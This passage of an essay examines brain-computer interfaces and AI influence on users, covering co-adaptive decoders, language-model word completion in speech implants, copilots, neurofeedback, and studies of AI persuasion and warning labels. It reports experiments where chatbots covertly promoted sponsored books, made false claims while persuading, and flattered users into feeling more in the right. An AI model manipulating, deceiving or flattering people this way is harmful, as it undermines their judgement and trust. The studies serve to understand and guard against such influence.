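Suppose the target is one unit to the right. The user produces a signal of strength E, and the decoder multiplies it by D. The cursor therefore moves D × E units and misses by 1 − DE. Each learner then changes its own number in whichever direction reduces the square of the miss:

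- **User:** new E = E + a × D × (1 − DE)
- **Decoder:** new D = D + b × E × (1 − DE)

Here a and b are the learning rates. If E starts at 0.5 and D at 1, the cursor gets halfway to the target. With both rates at 0.2, E rises to 0.6 and D to 1.05, so the next attempt gets 63% of the way. With both rates at 2, E and D would each rise to 1.5, and the cursor would travel 2.25 units. It would overshoot the target by 1.25 units, after falling 0.5 units short on the first attempt.

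Many combinations of D and the user's signal put the cursor exactly on the target. A decoder with D = 2 needs a signal of only 0.5, while one with D = 0.5 needs a signal of 2, so the second user works four times as hard. Madduri's full model also penalises both the user and the decoder for effort, so they settle at the point where greater accuracy would no longer justify the added effort. If both penalties have a weight of 0.25, the cursor stops three-quarters of the way to the target.

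Madduri tested the model on 14 people who followed a moving target with a cursor. They controlled the cursor with muscle signals picked up by electrodes on the forearm, so the results may not carry over fully to brain implants. People tracked the target less well with a fast-learning decoder than with a slow one, and they also changed their own way of controlling the cursor less. Madduri then penalised the decoder more heavily for effort, which made it less sensitive. The users' tracking improved just as much, but they put in more effort. With the more sensitive decoder, some people relaxed while others kept up their effort and moved the cursor faster, so they still had some choice about how to respond.

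These estimates of what users learned are open to question. Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, points out that a changing decoder also changes where the cursor goes, and so which situations the user reacts to. The estimate of the user's behaviour could therefore change even if she followed the same rule throughout. Waggoner concludes that the data show how the user and decoder behave together but don't isolate the user's learning. Adding small random changes to the decoder could isolate it. Madduri found that the muscle activity for a given direction changed in every participant, which suggests some learning, but Waggoner's objection is a good reason not to be precise about how much they learned from the decoder.

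Madduri's supervisors, Amy Orsborn and Sam Burden, hope the method will steer people towards better outcomes. In Gillam's *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (2026), Burden suggests a rehabilitation device that draws out muscle activity a therapist would struggle to explain in words. Meta, which sells a wristband that reads muscle signals, helped fund the work through its Reality Labs Research. A patient who wants her arm to recover would presumably welcome such steering, but the mathematics would work equally well for a goal she hadn't chosen.

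Engineers also have a reason to want the user's brain to change, because a practised user performs well. Orsborn, Moorman and colleagues (2014), in *Closed-Loop Decoder Adaptation Shapes Neural Plasticity for Skillful Neuroprosthetic Control*, combined decoder adaptation with the brain's own learning in monkeys. The animals developed a skill they could quickly recall each day, and how much the decoder adapted affected how much their neural activity changed. According to the review *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, completely retraining a decoder every day disrupts such learning, while occasional adjustments preserve it. Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015), in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, show that, under their model's assumptions, co-adaptation can't outperform the best fixed decoder used by someone who has learned it perfectly.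 Real users don't learn perfectly, though, and many would give up on a device that left all the learning to them.

### Changes the user can't see

A user can see whether the cursor reaches the target, but not which of her neurons moved it. Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024), in *Learning leaves a memory trace in motor cortex*, taught three monkeys to use a new decoder and then switched them back to the familiar one. The monkeys soon controlled the cursor as well as before, but their neural activity had changed, and would now have worked better with the new decoder than it would have before they learned it. Most of the change was in aspects of the activity that didn't affect the cursor, so it wouldn't have shown on the screen.

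The traces that learning to use an interface leaves in the brain need not be harmful. Losey and colleagues compare this to a skier who learns to snowboard and then goes back to skiing, and they suggest that such traces help the brain to keep several skills at once. *Making brain–computer interfaces as reliable as muscles* says that a skill learned for an interface shares neurons and synapses with ordinary skills and has to reach a balance with them. A person with no remaining hand movement may have little to lose from a new balance. Someone with working hands who uses an interface for convenience would have more reason to ask how it affects her other skills.

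Neurofeedback, in which people see or hear a measure of their own brain activity and try to change it, is a more troubling example. People usually know what they are training, such as relaxation or attention, but the training can work without their knowing. *Perceptual Learning Incepted by Decoded fMRI Neurofeedback Without Stimulus Presentation* (Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which people in a brain scanner tried to make a disc on a screen grow by somehow changing their brain activity. The disc grew when activity in their visual cortex resembled the pattern for stripes at a particular angle. After several days, the participants were better at recognising stripes at that angle, although they hadn't known what made the disc grow and hadn't seen the stripes during training.

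The same group later trained people's preferences for faces in *Differential Activation Patterns in the Same Brain Region Led to Opposite Emotional States* (2016). They showed participants faces the participants neither liked nor disliked, and rewarded activity in the cingulate cortex that resembled either the pattern for liking or the pattern for disliking. Participants came to like the faces more or less, depending on which pattern the researchers had rewarded.

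The participants received the feedback through their eyes, without brain stimulation, so the influence was indirect and presumptively allowed on Bublitz's definition. But the disc gave them no reason to like a face, and they couldn't question an aim they didn't know about. Douglas's criterion would count this kind of influence as interference, though the participants had at least agreed to take part in an experiment. The method is impractical for selling products because it needs an expensive scanner and hours of willing effort, but it shows that a device can change what someone likes by reading their brain activity and rewarding particular patterns.

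### When the device finishes the sentence

A speech decoder rarely relies on brain signals alone. It combines them with a language model, a program that estimates which words are likely to come next. Suppose a woman with a speech implant tries to tell a friend, "I can't see you tomorrow." Her brain signals favour "can't" over "can" by 3 to 1. The language model, which has learned from other people's sentences, favours "can" by 9 to 1. To combine the two, the decoder multiplies the odds:

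1. The brain signals give odds of 1 to 3 for "can".
2. The language model gives odds of 9 to 1 for "can".
3. Together they give 9 to 3, or 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75% for "can".

If the device displays the likelier word, her friend reads "I can see you tomorrow." The brain signals favoured the right word, but they would have had to favour it by more than 9 to 1 to outweigh the language model.

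The calculation is sound. If the model's odds are accurate for her, "can" will be right three times out of four when the evidence looks like this. Language models also make decoders much more useful. In *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (2023), Willett, Kunz and colleagues reported that their implant got 23.8% of words wrong with a vocabulary of 125,000. Reprocessing the same recordings of brain activity with a better language model reduced the figure to 17.4%. But language models are biased towards what people usually say, so the errors fall more heavily on someone who is refusing an invitation that most people accept, or who has an odd sense of humour.

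Current systems can be far more accurate. The implant used by the man with ALS described earlier got only about one word in 40 wrong. If errors were spread evenly and independently, more than a fifth of his ten-word sentences would still contain at least one. He would have to notice each error and decide whether to correct it.

In *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) want AI agents to take a more active part in brain–computer interfaces, but they raise this burden as an objection to their own view. Users may have to check the output constantly, and a plausible error is harder to catch than gibberish. Correcting it may also take several exchanges through a slow interface. They reply that an agent could show how confident it is and ask the user when it is unsure. In the example, the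 device could display "can" and "can't" side by side. That would be worthwhile for a word that reverses the meaning, but a user asked about every doubtful word would soon want to switch the questions off.

In *Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator*, Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov (2026) worry about systems that do much more of the writing. An interface might detect only the topic and that the user agrees, and a language model trained on her old messages would then compose the full reply. They fear the result would be polished but alien to her. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't test how often this happens. The worry applies much less to a decoder that follows each word a person tries to say, because she has already chosen the words. With a composed reply, she may have had no exact wording in mind, so she can check only whether it is close enough to what she meant.

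A user's sense of which output is close enough to what she meant may gradually change. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech interfaces, notes that people use feedback to control their speech, so a decoder that changes the feedback may also reshape the processes it measures. A user might start avoiding jokes that the device gets wrong. If she reads thousands of sentences that are slightly more polite than the ones she would have composed, she might also begin to think of them as her usual style. This is speculative for implants, but suggested text can shift the opinions of people who write with it.

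### Copilots

Programs also help to steer cursors and robotic arms, and researchers have long used this help for calibration. In a monkey experiment, *Frontal and parietal planning signals encode adapted motor commands*, the computer at first contributed 70% of the cursor's movement, and the researchers reduced its share in steps to zero. In *How different immersive environments affect intracortical brain computer interfaces*, which studied two people with implants, the computer temporarily kept a virtual arm on the path to its target. After calibration, the users in both studies controlled the movement alone.

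An AI copilot keeps helping the user throughout a task. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, combined an EEG decoder with programs that helped users reach their goals. With a copilot, a participant with paralysis hit targets with the cursor at 3.9 times the previous rate. The participant could also use a robotic arm to move blocks to chosen places, which had been impossible without the copilot. The copilot gave the person much more control over what happened, but it is less clear how much of each movement was the person's own.

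Users themselves may not be able to tell how much control they have. Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, altered what people saw while they used a brain–computer interface. People usually felt less in control when the movement on the screen differed from the decoded one. But when the alteration corrected a badly controlled movement, they could feel more in control, even though the computer was doing more. They seem to have judged their control by the result. This is reassuring for anyone who wants a copilot to feel natural, but it also makes a user's sense of control poor evidence of how much control she has.

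A copilot that correctly guesses a user's goal does her no harm by taking over some of the steering. It could harm her if it became better at an easier goal instead. *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) uses the term "neuroadaptive overfitting" for cases where an AI's help improves a convenient short-term measure but worsens the long-term outcomes that matter to the user. Suppose a developer rewards a communication aid for finishing messages quickly. The aid might come to offer short, agreeable replies because people accept them without editing. The user would finish messages faster every month, and she might hardly notice that she had stopped telling long stories.

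### A forecast that became part of someone

A device can influence its user in a third way, without carrying out any action for them. In an Australian trial, electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded activity in people with epilepsy, and an algorithm estimated their risk of a seizure. A handheld unit showed a red light when the risk was high, white when it was moderate and blue when it was low. The device never stimulated the brain to prevent a seizure, and users decided for themselves whether to take medication, stay at home or carry on as planned.

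Frédéric Gilbert and colleagues interviewed six of the participants for *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2019). Some had gained confidence and a stronger sense of control, but the device could also cause severe distress and a feeling of having lost control. One woman said the device had become her. After the company that made it ran out of money, surgeons removed her implant, and she felt she had lost part of herself.

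Evidence from six interviews warrants the same caution that Gilbert urged about DBS and personality, but the woman's account is hard to reconcile with the idea that writing to the brain threatens identity while reading from it threatens only privacy. A coloured light was enough to change how she saw herself. She also seems to have valued the change, and the worst harm came from taking the device away.

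She could see the light and could, in principle, ignore it. But she had no good way to check the forecast, because she needed the device for seizures she couldn't feel coming. If she ignored a red light, she might have a seizure in the street. If she took her medication and nothing happened, she couldn't tell whether the forecast had been wrong or the medication had worked. A person in that position has good reason to trust a device that has usually been right, and after a year she may no longer think of its forecasts as advice.

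### What the user can check

The user of a speech decoder knows what she was trying to say, so she doesn't need to research whether "can" is correct. People rarely have this advantage with AI output. If the device shows her the sentence before the loudspeaker plays it, she can also stop an error before anyone hears it. The user of an adaptive stimulator can't review and approve a change to her mood before the current causes it. Reading has this advantage over writing even when the decoder is fairly inaccurate, provided the user has the time and energy to make corrections.

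People who use these interfaces often leave a sentence uncorrected without endorsing it. A man who can produce only 30 words a minute may let a slightly wrong sentence stand because his visitor is already answering it. If a developer then trained the system on every uncorrected sentence, it would learn from the ones he was too tired to fix as well as the ones he meant. It would be better to train only on sentences he had explicitly confirmed, though there would be fewer of them.

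The advantage also shrinks when his own intention changes. He can compare a sentence with what he meant to say this morning, but not easily with what he would have said two years ago, before he got used to the device. He also can't inspect how his neurons have adapted to the decoder. Similar changes happen without implants, since people pick up phrases from their friends and pianists' brains change with practice. But unlike a friend's phrases, the decoder's reach him as the result of his own attempt to speak.

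Developers could make the slower changes easier to find. A speech implant could store what the decoder would have produced with a much weaker language model, and every few months the user or someone he trusted could compare that text with the implant's actual output. The weaker model's version would contain more errors, so it wouldn't be a reliable record of what he tried to say. But the comparison would probably show if the stronger model kept removing the same swear word or turning refusals into acceptances.

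## How far people evaluate what an AI shows or tells them

The user of a speech implant can compare the decoder's sentence with the one she tried to say. Someone typing on an ordinary keyboard also knows what she means to write, yet AI suggestions can still change her opinion of the subject. This casts doubt on the claim that text changes beliefs only through the reader's judgement, which seemed to be the main advantage of text over stimulation.

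### Suggestions that arrive mid-sentence

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. The others had an assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The suggestions were usually positive about social media for half of this group and negative for the other half. People with an assistant were about twice as likely as people writing alone to argue for the view its suggestions supported. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those given positive suggestions said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

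The shift in the survey was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation in either direction, but few people noticed the assistant's slant. Only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, thought its suggestions were unbalanced. Laziness doesn't fully explain the result, because people wrote nearly two-thirds of their sentences without any help, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the post leaned towards the assistant's side.

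Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues continued this work with 2,582 people in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. According to Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, opinions on standardised testing moved nearly half a point on a five-point scale towards the view the AI assistant favoured. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of its suggested words. In a second experiment, on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking, warning people about the bias didn't reduce the shift.

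Another group in the first experiment read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and this had less effect. If people had only been weighing the arguments, the list should have worked about as well. They may have skimmed it, but the difference suggests that writing with the assistant influenced people for reasons unrelated to the quality of its arguments. One possible reason is that people partly work out what they think from what they have just written.

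People may also knowingly accept text that misrepresents them. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 2,939 people write about politics with and without AI. Readers thought the writers sounded more opinionated and more competent when they used AI. The writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text, even after the researchers had made them aware of the problem.

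### Arguing with a chatbot

Persuasion is easier to notice when a chatbot argues openly for a policy than when it comes through an autocomplete suggestion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, shifted their ratings 11.8 points further than those of a control group. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original shift.

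Conversation was 41% more persuasive than a single 200-word message with one model and 52% more with another. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than a point. Telling models to focus on facts and evidence helped much more, producing an average shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers told models only to be as persuasive as possible.

Many of these claims were wrong. Overall, 81% of the claims the researchers checked were accurate, but for that version of GPT-4o the figure fell from 78% to 62% when its instructions emphasised facts. A model trying to produce 25 relevant facts in a few minutes may run out of true ones. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

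*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared newer models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Later, 43 of them returned after coaching in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The researchers also limited one version of the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed.

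| Persuader | Words per message | Time per message | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points lower |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points lower |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points lower |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | – |

The restricted AI did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted AI. The unrestricted AI's advantage therefore seems to have come from how much information it could deliver, but the restriction changed both length and speed, so it's unclear which mattered more.

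The shifts had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. One conversation therefore has little lasting effect on people's political views, but nobody has yet tested whether regular conversations would maintain the initial shift.

Chatbots can also get people to act. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, a short conversation raised the share of people who signed a real petition, with their name and email address, by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Giving facts was the most effective way to change opinions in these experiments but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated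 among people who already supported the cause, so many of them may have needed prompting more than an argument. Such prompting could respect their judgement, or it could get them to sign before they had thought it over.

### Were they judging?

The experiments with debaters offer mixed evidence on how people reach these new opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim may add a little weight, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person, or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Only in the third case would people largely avoid judging the content, and the data can't distinguish between the three explanations.

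They also considered whether long, rapid messages left people too little time to think of objections. Opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade faster, so if that had happened, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the debaters' and canvassers', but it didn't.

The results on accuracy are more worrying. People were barely more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up when more of the partner's claims were false (the correlation was 0.05), and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. By Douglas's criterion, these opinions were sensitive to the reasons people read, but hardly to whether those reasons were true.

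People may still have used their judgement. A juror who convicts on forged evidence has still weighed it, and might have acquitted if the forged evidence had favoured the defendant. She can't check the evidence from the courtroom, so reading it more carefully wouldn't help. Similarly, a false statistic looks like a true one, and most people don't know enough about British policy to spot a wrong figure in the middle of a chat.

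People become more critical when they have a reason to distrust the source. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who each held an economic belief that most economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT then tried to change their minds. Some participants first read that it was biased against their own party. Those who read the strongest version of this message shifted their views 28% less than people who had read nothing, and they wrote more and argued back more.

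This is fairly good evidence that readers evaluate an AI as well as absorbing what it tells them. But almost three-quarters of the effect remained. The AI in this experiment was also arguing for the expert view, so the suspicious participants, who resisted it more, ended up further from what economists think.

### Salesmen and flatterers

People who ask a chatbot for help have less reason to be suspicious than people who are debating one. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue, a fifth of which the researchers had secretly marked as sponsored. When people used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, barely more than chance. When they used a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2% did.

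Fewer than one in four people in that group noticed any steering. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide what it was doing, it became less effective, but 40.7% of people still chose a sponsored book and only 14.6% noticed any bias. In each group, roughly a third of participants kept their book when offered a dollar instead. In the groups the chatbot had tried to persuade, that share fell by only about five percentage points after participants learned which books were sponsored. Perhaps the people who kept their book liked it, and steering someone towards one readable novel out of hundreds does little harm. The same technique would matter more if the chatbot were recommending a loan or a medicine.

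Flattery is harder to notice because it is based on the user's own account of events. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 language models on requests for advice. On general questions, the models endorsed the user's actions 47% more often than human advisers did. They also sided with the user in 51% of disputes where a large online forum had judged the user to be wrong.

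In one experiment, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering AI or a critical one. Those who talked to the flattering AI rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the AI more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. People called the flattering AI objective about as often as the critical one.

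The researchers had instructed the critical AI to treat the user's behaviour as unjustified, so some of the gap may come from harsh criticism rather than flattery. An intention to come back also isn't dependence, which would take months to show. But if people prefer the adviser that agrees with them and can't tell that it is doing so, companies that train their models on users' ratings will tend to produce more flattery without intending to.

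### Steering neurons through the eyes

Everything so far changed what people thought or did. Some neuroscientists have used a screen to aim at the neurons themselves. Pouya Bashivan and colleagues did this in 2019 with V4, an area in the middle of the brain's visual system. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, which reuses such recordings from three macaque monkeys, and the review *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* describe the method:

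1. Researchers show a monkey natural-looking pictures, 640 in this case, and record how strongly neurons at each site respond.
2. They use an artificial network trained to recognise images to build a model that predicts each site's response to any picture.
3. A program adjusts the pixels of a new image until the model predicts very high activity at a chosen site, or high activity there and little elsewhere.
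4. They show the monkey the new image and check whether the neurons respond as predicted.

The review reports that the responses matched the predictions. The electrodes in this method only recorded, and the influence reached the monkey through its eyes.

Later researchers have extended the idea. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, a monkey neuron's firing rate, instead of a model, provided the score for each image, and a program used the scores to design the next batch. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* applied image selection and synthesis to people. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* describes images designed to strongly activate a model of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. That comes closer to steering a mood, though frightening people with images doesn't require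 such a model, as film directors have shown for a century.

In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues, 2024), five people read 1,000 six-word sentences in a brain scanner, and the researchers trained a model based on GPT-2 to predict how strongly the brain's language areas would respond to each. They then used the model to choose, from about 1.8 million sentences, the 250 predicted to produce the strongest response and the 250 predicted to produce the weakest. In three new readers, the first set raised the response by 85.7% compared with ordinary sentences, and the second lowered it by 97.5%. In four more readers, scanned with a different procedure, the increase was 12.9% and the decrease was 56.6%.

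For example, "Turin loves me not, nor will" raised activity in the language areas, and "We were sitting on the couch" lowered it. These areas are apparently more active when people read surprising or slightly malformed sentences. Reading the first sentence didn't change anyone's opinion of Turin, so controlling a brain area's activity is very different from controlling what a person believes.

These experiments still suggest that images and sentences can be aimed at a neural target, as electrodes can. Under Bublitz's definition they are indirect influences, even though the researchers chose them for their predicted effect on the brain rather than their meaning. A reader could fully understand such a sentence without knowing why she was shown it.

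### Differences that better technology could remove

Text can clearly influence people without their evaluating it, and at present it has far more influence than AI that stimulates the brain. Chatbots reach more than a billion people, while only a few hundred thousand have a deep brain stimulator, and few of those devices adjust their own stimulation. The gap exists mostly because, with current technology, stimulation strong enough to change mood reliably usually requires surgery. A headset that changed mood reliably could spread as fast as headphones did.

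Text is also more precise than brain stimulation, since nobody has yet used an electric current to implant a chosen belief. Better electrodes might narrow this gap, but hardware won't easily match a shared language, in which one sentence gives millions of people roughly the same idea. A stimulator would probably have to be calibrated to how each brain represents an idea before it could write the idea there. If it instead delivered words as sound, as a cochlear implant does, it would have the precision of language, and the listener could judge what she heard.

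A chat log lets a user reread an argument the next morning, look up its figures and show it to her sister. A stimulator could also keep a log, and a chatbot could delete its messages, so whether a record exists depends on design. What someone can learn from the record depends more on whether the AI produces text or stimulates the brain. The sister can read the chatbot's argument and look for flaws in it. She could learn from a stimulator's log when it delivered one milliamp for six seconds, but she would have no argument to assess.

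The route also explains why readers have to understand a message for it to influence them, while stimulation can work without being understood, at least when it delivers a feeling and not a message. Understanding a message gives readers a chance to evaluate it, but they often don't, and with false statistics they may be unable to. Other people can help them evaluate it. A regulator could have someone check a chatbot's claims, or make its messages both shorter and slower, a combination that removed the AI's advantage over coached debaters. A user could ask a second AI for arguments against what the first one said. If stimulation makes someone feel tired, a regulator could limit the dose, but no one could offer a counterargument because the stimulation contains no argument.

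## Whether knowing that an input is artificial lets a person discount it

Discounting an input means giving it less weight because of what one knows about its source. A person can't argue with a feeling produced by brain stimulation, but they might trust it less if they know where it came from, as people do with a salesman's compliments. Discounting may be the best protection left to someone who can't stop a device from producing a sensation or a mood.

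### The ideal case

Suppose a woman is using a robotic hand to reach for a glass in a dark cupboard, and the hand sends touch signals to an implant in her brain. She feels a touch 90% of the time when the hand is against the glass and 10% of the time when it isn't. So feeling a touch multiplies the odds that she has found the glass by 90/10, or 9.

Now suppose that a program sometimes triggers the touch whatever the hand has met, and let q be the chance that it did so this time. She can work out how much the touch should count:

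1. If the glass is there, the chance of a touch is q + 0.9 × (1 − q). The program guarantees a touch when it acts, and otherwise the usual 90% applies.
2. If the glass isn't there, the chance is q + 0.1 × (1 − q).
3. Dividing the first number by the second gives the amount by which she should multiply her odds.

| q | Chance of a touch if the glass is there | Chance if it isn't | Odds multiply by | Her belief, starting from 50% |
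|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 4.8 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 1.7 | 63% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Even a small chance of interference makes the touch much weaker evidence. At q = 0.1 it loses nearly half its force, and at q = 1 she should ignore it.

To do this calculation, she has to know how reliable the touch is when nobody interferes, how often the program interferes, and that it does so whether or not the glass is there. If the program triggered touches mainly when the glass was missing, a touch could even be evidence that she hadn't found it. If she read in the manual only that the device "may generate sensations", she would know none of this.

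A light that came on whenever the program acted would make discounting much easier, because q would be 1 when the light was on and 0 when it was off. But it would have to be reliable. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an "implied truth effect" in research on warning labels. When only some items carry a warning, people find the others more credible, even after researchers explain the labelling policy. A light that missed one artificial touch in five could make her trust those touches more than if she had no light.

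### The line still looks longer

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line with fins that open outwards at its ends looks longer than a line of the same length with arrowheads at its ends. A person who measures the lines will believe that they are equal, but one will still look longer. She also can't learn that they are equal just by looking. As *Illusion as a Cognitive Clash Rooted in Perception* points out, she needs a ruler, a change to the drawing or somebody's word.

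Psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether beliefs can ever change how things look, an effect they call cognitive penetration. Firestone and Scholl (2016), in *Cognition does not affect perception*, counted more than 175 papers since 1995 that reported such effects, for example that hills look steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks. They argue that none provides compelling evidence. Lammers, de Haan and Pinto (2017), in *No Evidence of Narrowly Defined Cognitive Penetrability in Unambiguous Vision*, point out that most of the studies can't tell a change in perception from a change in memory or judgement, since someone wearing a heavy backpack may call a hill steep without seeing it any differently.

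Macpherson (2015), in *Cognitive Penetration and Predictive Coding*, thinks that beliefs can sometimes alter experience. An illusion that persists when a person knows about it shows only that one piece of knowledge fails to change one experience. She also argues that the belief must affect the experience in the right way. Someone might worry so much about an alien invasion that they get a migraine and see flashing lights that happen to look like a spaceship's. The belief caused the lights, but worrying about an exam would have caused the same ones, so the belief did not affect the experience in the right way.

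*Minimal theory of 3D vision* offers a third view, that people see the two lines as equal but automatically misjudge what they see. Knowing that the lines are equal doesn't stop the misjudgement, just as knowing that you are in France doesn't stop you from reading a street sign in English.

This dispute has limited bearing on discounting, because on all three views a person can believe that the lines are equal while something in her mind still treats them as unequal. Likewise, an implant user could keep feeling a tap on the shoulder while correctly believing that nobody is there. That would be harmless unless the tap also affected what she did.

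An experiment on reaching suggests that an input can affect behaviour even when people know it is meaningless. Kim, Morehead and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant errors reveal limitations in motor correction*, asked people to move a hidden hand straight to a target while a cursor moved on a screen. The cursor always moved at a fixed angle from the target, wherever the hand went. The researchers explained this and told everyone to ignore the cursor, so in effect the participants knew that q was 1. All seven groups that saw an offset cursor adapted to it anyway. In a longer version, people's reaches ended up about 25 degrees off, whether the cursor had been off by 1.75, 3.5 or 15 degrees. According to *Motor biases reflect a misalignment between visual and proprioceptive reference frames*, people in such experiments don't notice that their reaches are changing.

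These people's movements drifted even though their beliefs about the cursor were correct. But automatic correction of movement is a special case, and opinions may not drift in the same way.

### Corrections that don't fully work

A correction that comes late can similarly fail to undo a belief. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes a standard experiment in which people read 10 to 15 statements about an event such as a warehouse fire. An early statement implies that someone had stored flammable liquids carelessly, and a later one withdraws this. The researchers then ask questions that require inference, such as what could have caused the explosions. People often still mention the liquids, even when they remember the correction and even when the researchers warned them beforehand that false information tends to persist. Psychologists call this the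 continued-influence effect.

*Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* says that corrections usually make people rely less on a false claim, but that these people often still rely on it more than people who never read it. *You don’t have to tell a story!* found that the false claim had a "small but reliable" effect after correction, and that corrections worked less well after a delay. *Did he or didn’t he?*, which combined three experiments on impressions of people, found no conclusive evidence of any continued influence.

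If stimulated moods leave similar traces, it would matter a great deal when a person learns of the stimulation. Suppose a woman learns at dinner that her stimulator made her gloomy all afternoon. By then she may have decided that a colleague dislikes her. She can stop trusting the gloom at once, but she would also have to reconsider what she concluded while gloomy, and she may not remember all of it.

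### What an AI label leaves out

Researchers can test discounting directly by labeling AI-written messages, which tells people about the source before or while they read. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message supporting a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. An AI had written all the messages, but the researchers told some people that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human expert, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The labels made no significant difference to this effect, although nearly 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it.

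Calling the model an "expert" may have cancelled out some distrust. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes another study in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label said an AI had written them. But Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of a message don't necessarily match how much it changes their minds.

It isn't obvious that readers should discount a message just because an AI wrote it. How far they should trust it depends mainly on whether it would have been different if the facts had been different. They can't tell that just from knowing that the writer was an AI, and a human lobbyist may ignore the facts more than a chatbot does.

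Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a more useful kind of label, which showed people the chatbot's instructions. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. At least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI, so this label gave them almost no new information. A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, which were to argue for a set position and hide that it was trying to persuade, and their support rose by only 6.3 points.

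Those instructions told people that the chatbot would have argued for the policy whatever the truth was, which is close to saying that q is high. In response, people argued back more. Half of the effect remained, but this doesn't necessarily mean that they failed to discount, because a fact can be true and relevant even if the speaker would have said something else had it been false. People also learned from the instructions that something had been concealed, and they may have reacted to that as much as to the chatbot's aim.

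Warnings about flattery have worked less well. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real quarrel with a chatbot that took their side. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning slightly reduced their trust in the chatbot and how objective they thought it was. But it had no detectable effect on how right they thought they had been, or on whether they planned to apologise or make amends.

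Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warnings affect people's deliberate assessment of a chatbot, while flattery may work by making them feel understood, a feeling that no warning reduced. If so, knowing that a mood was artificially induced may do little to help people discount it. People may also have thought that the warning applied only to others. A banner that pointed to a particular flattering sentence might have worked better than a general one.

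### Forgetting the source

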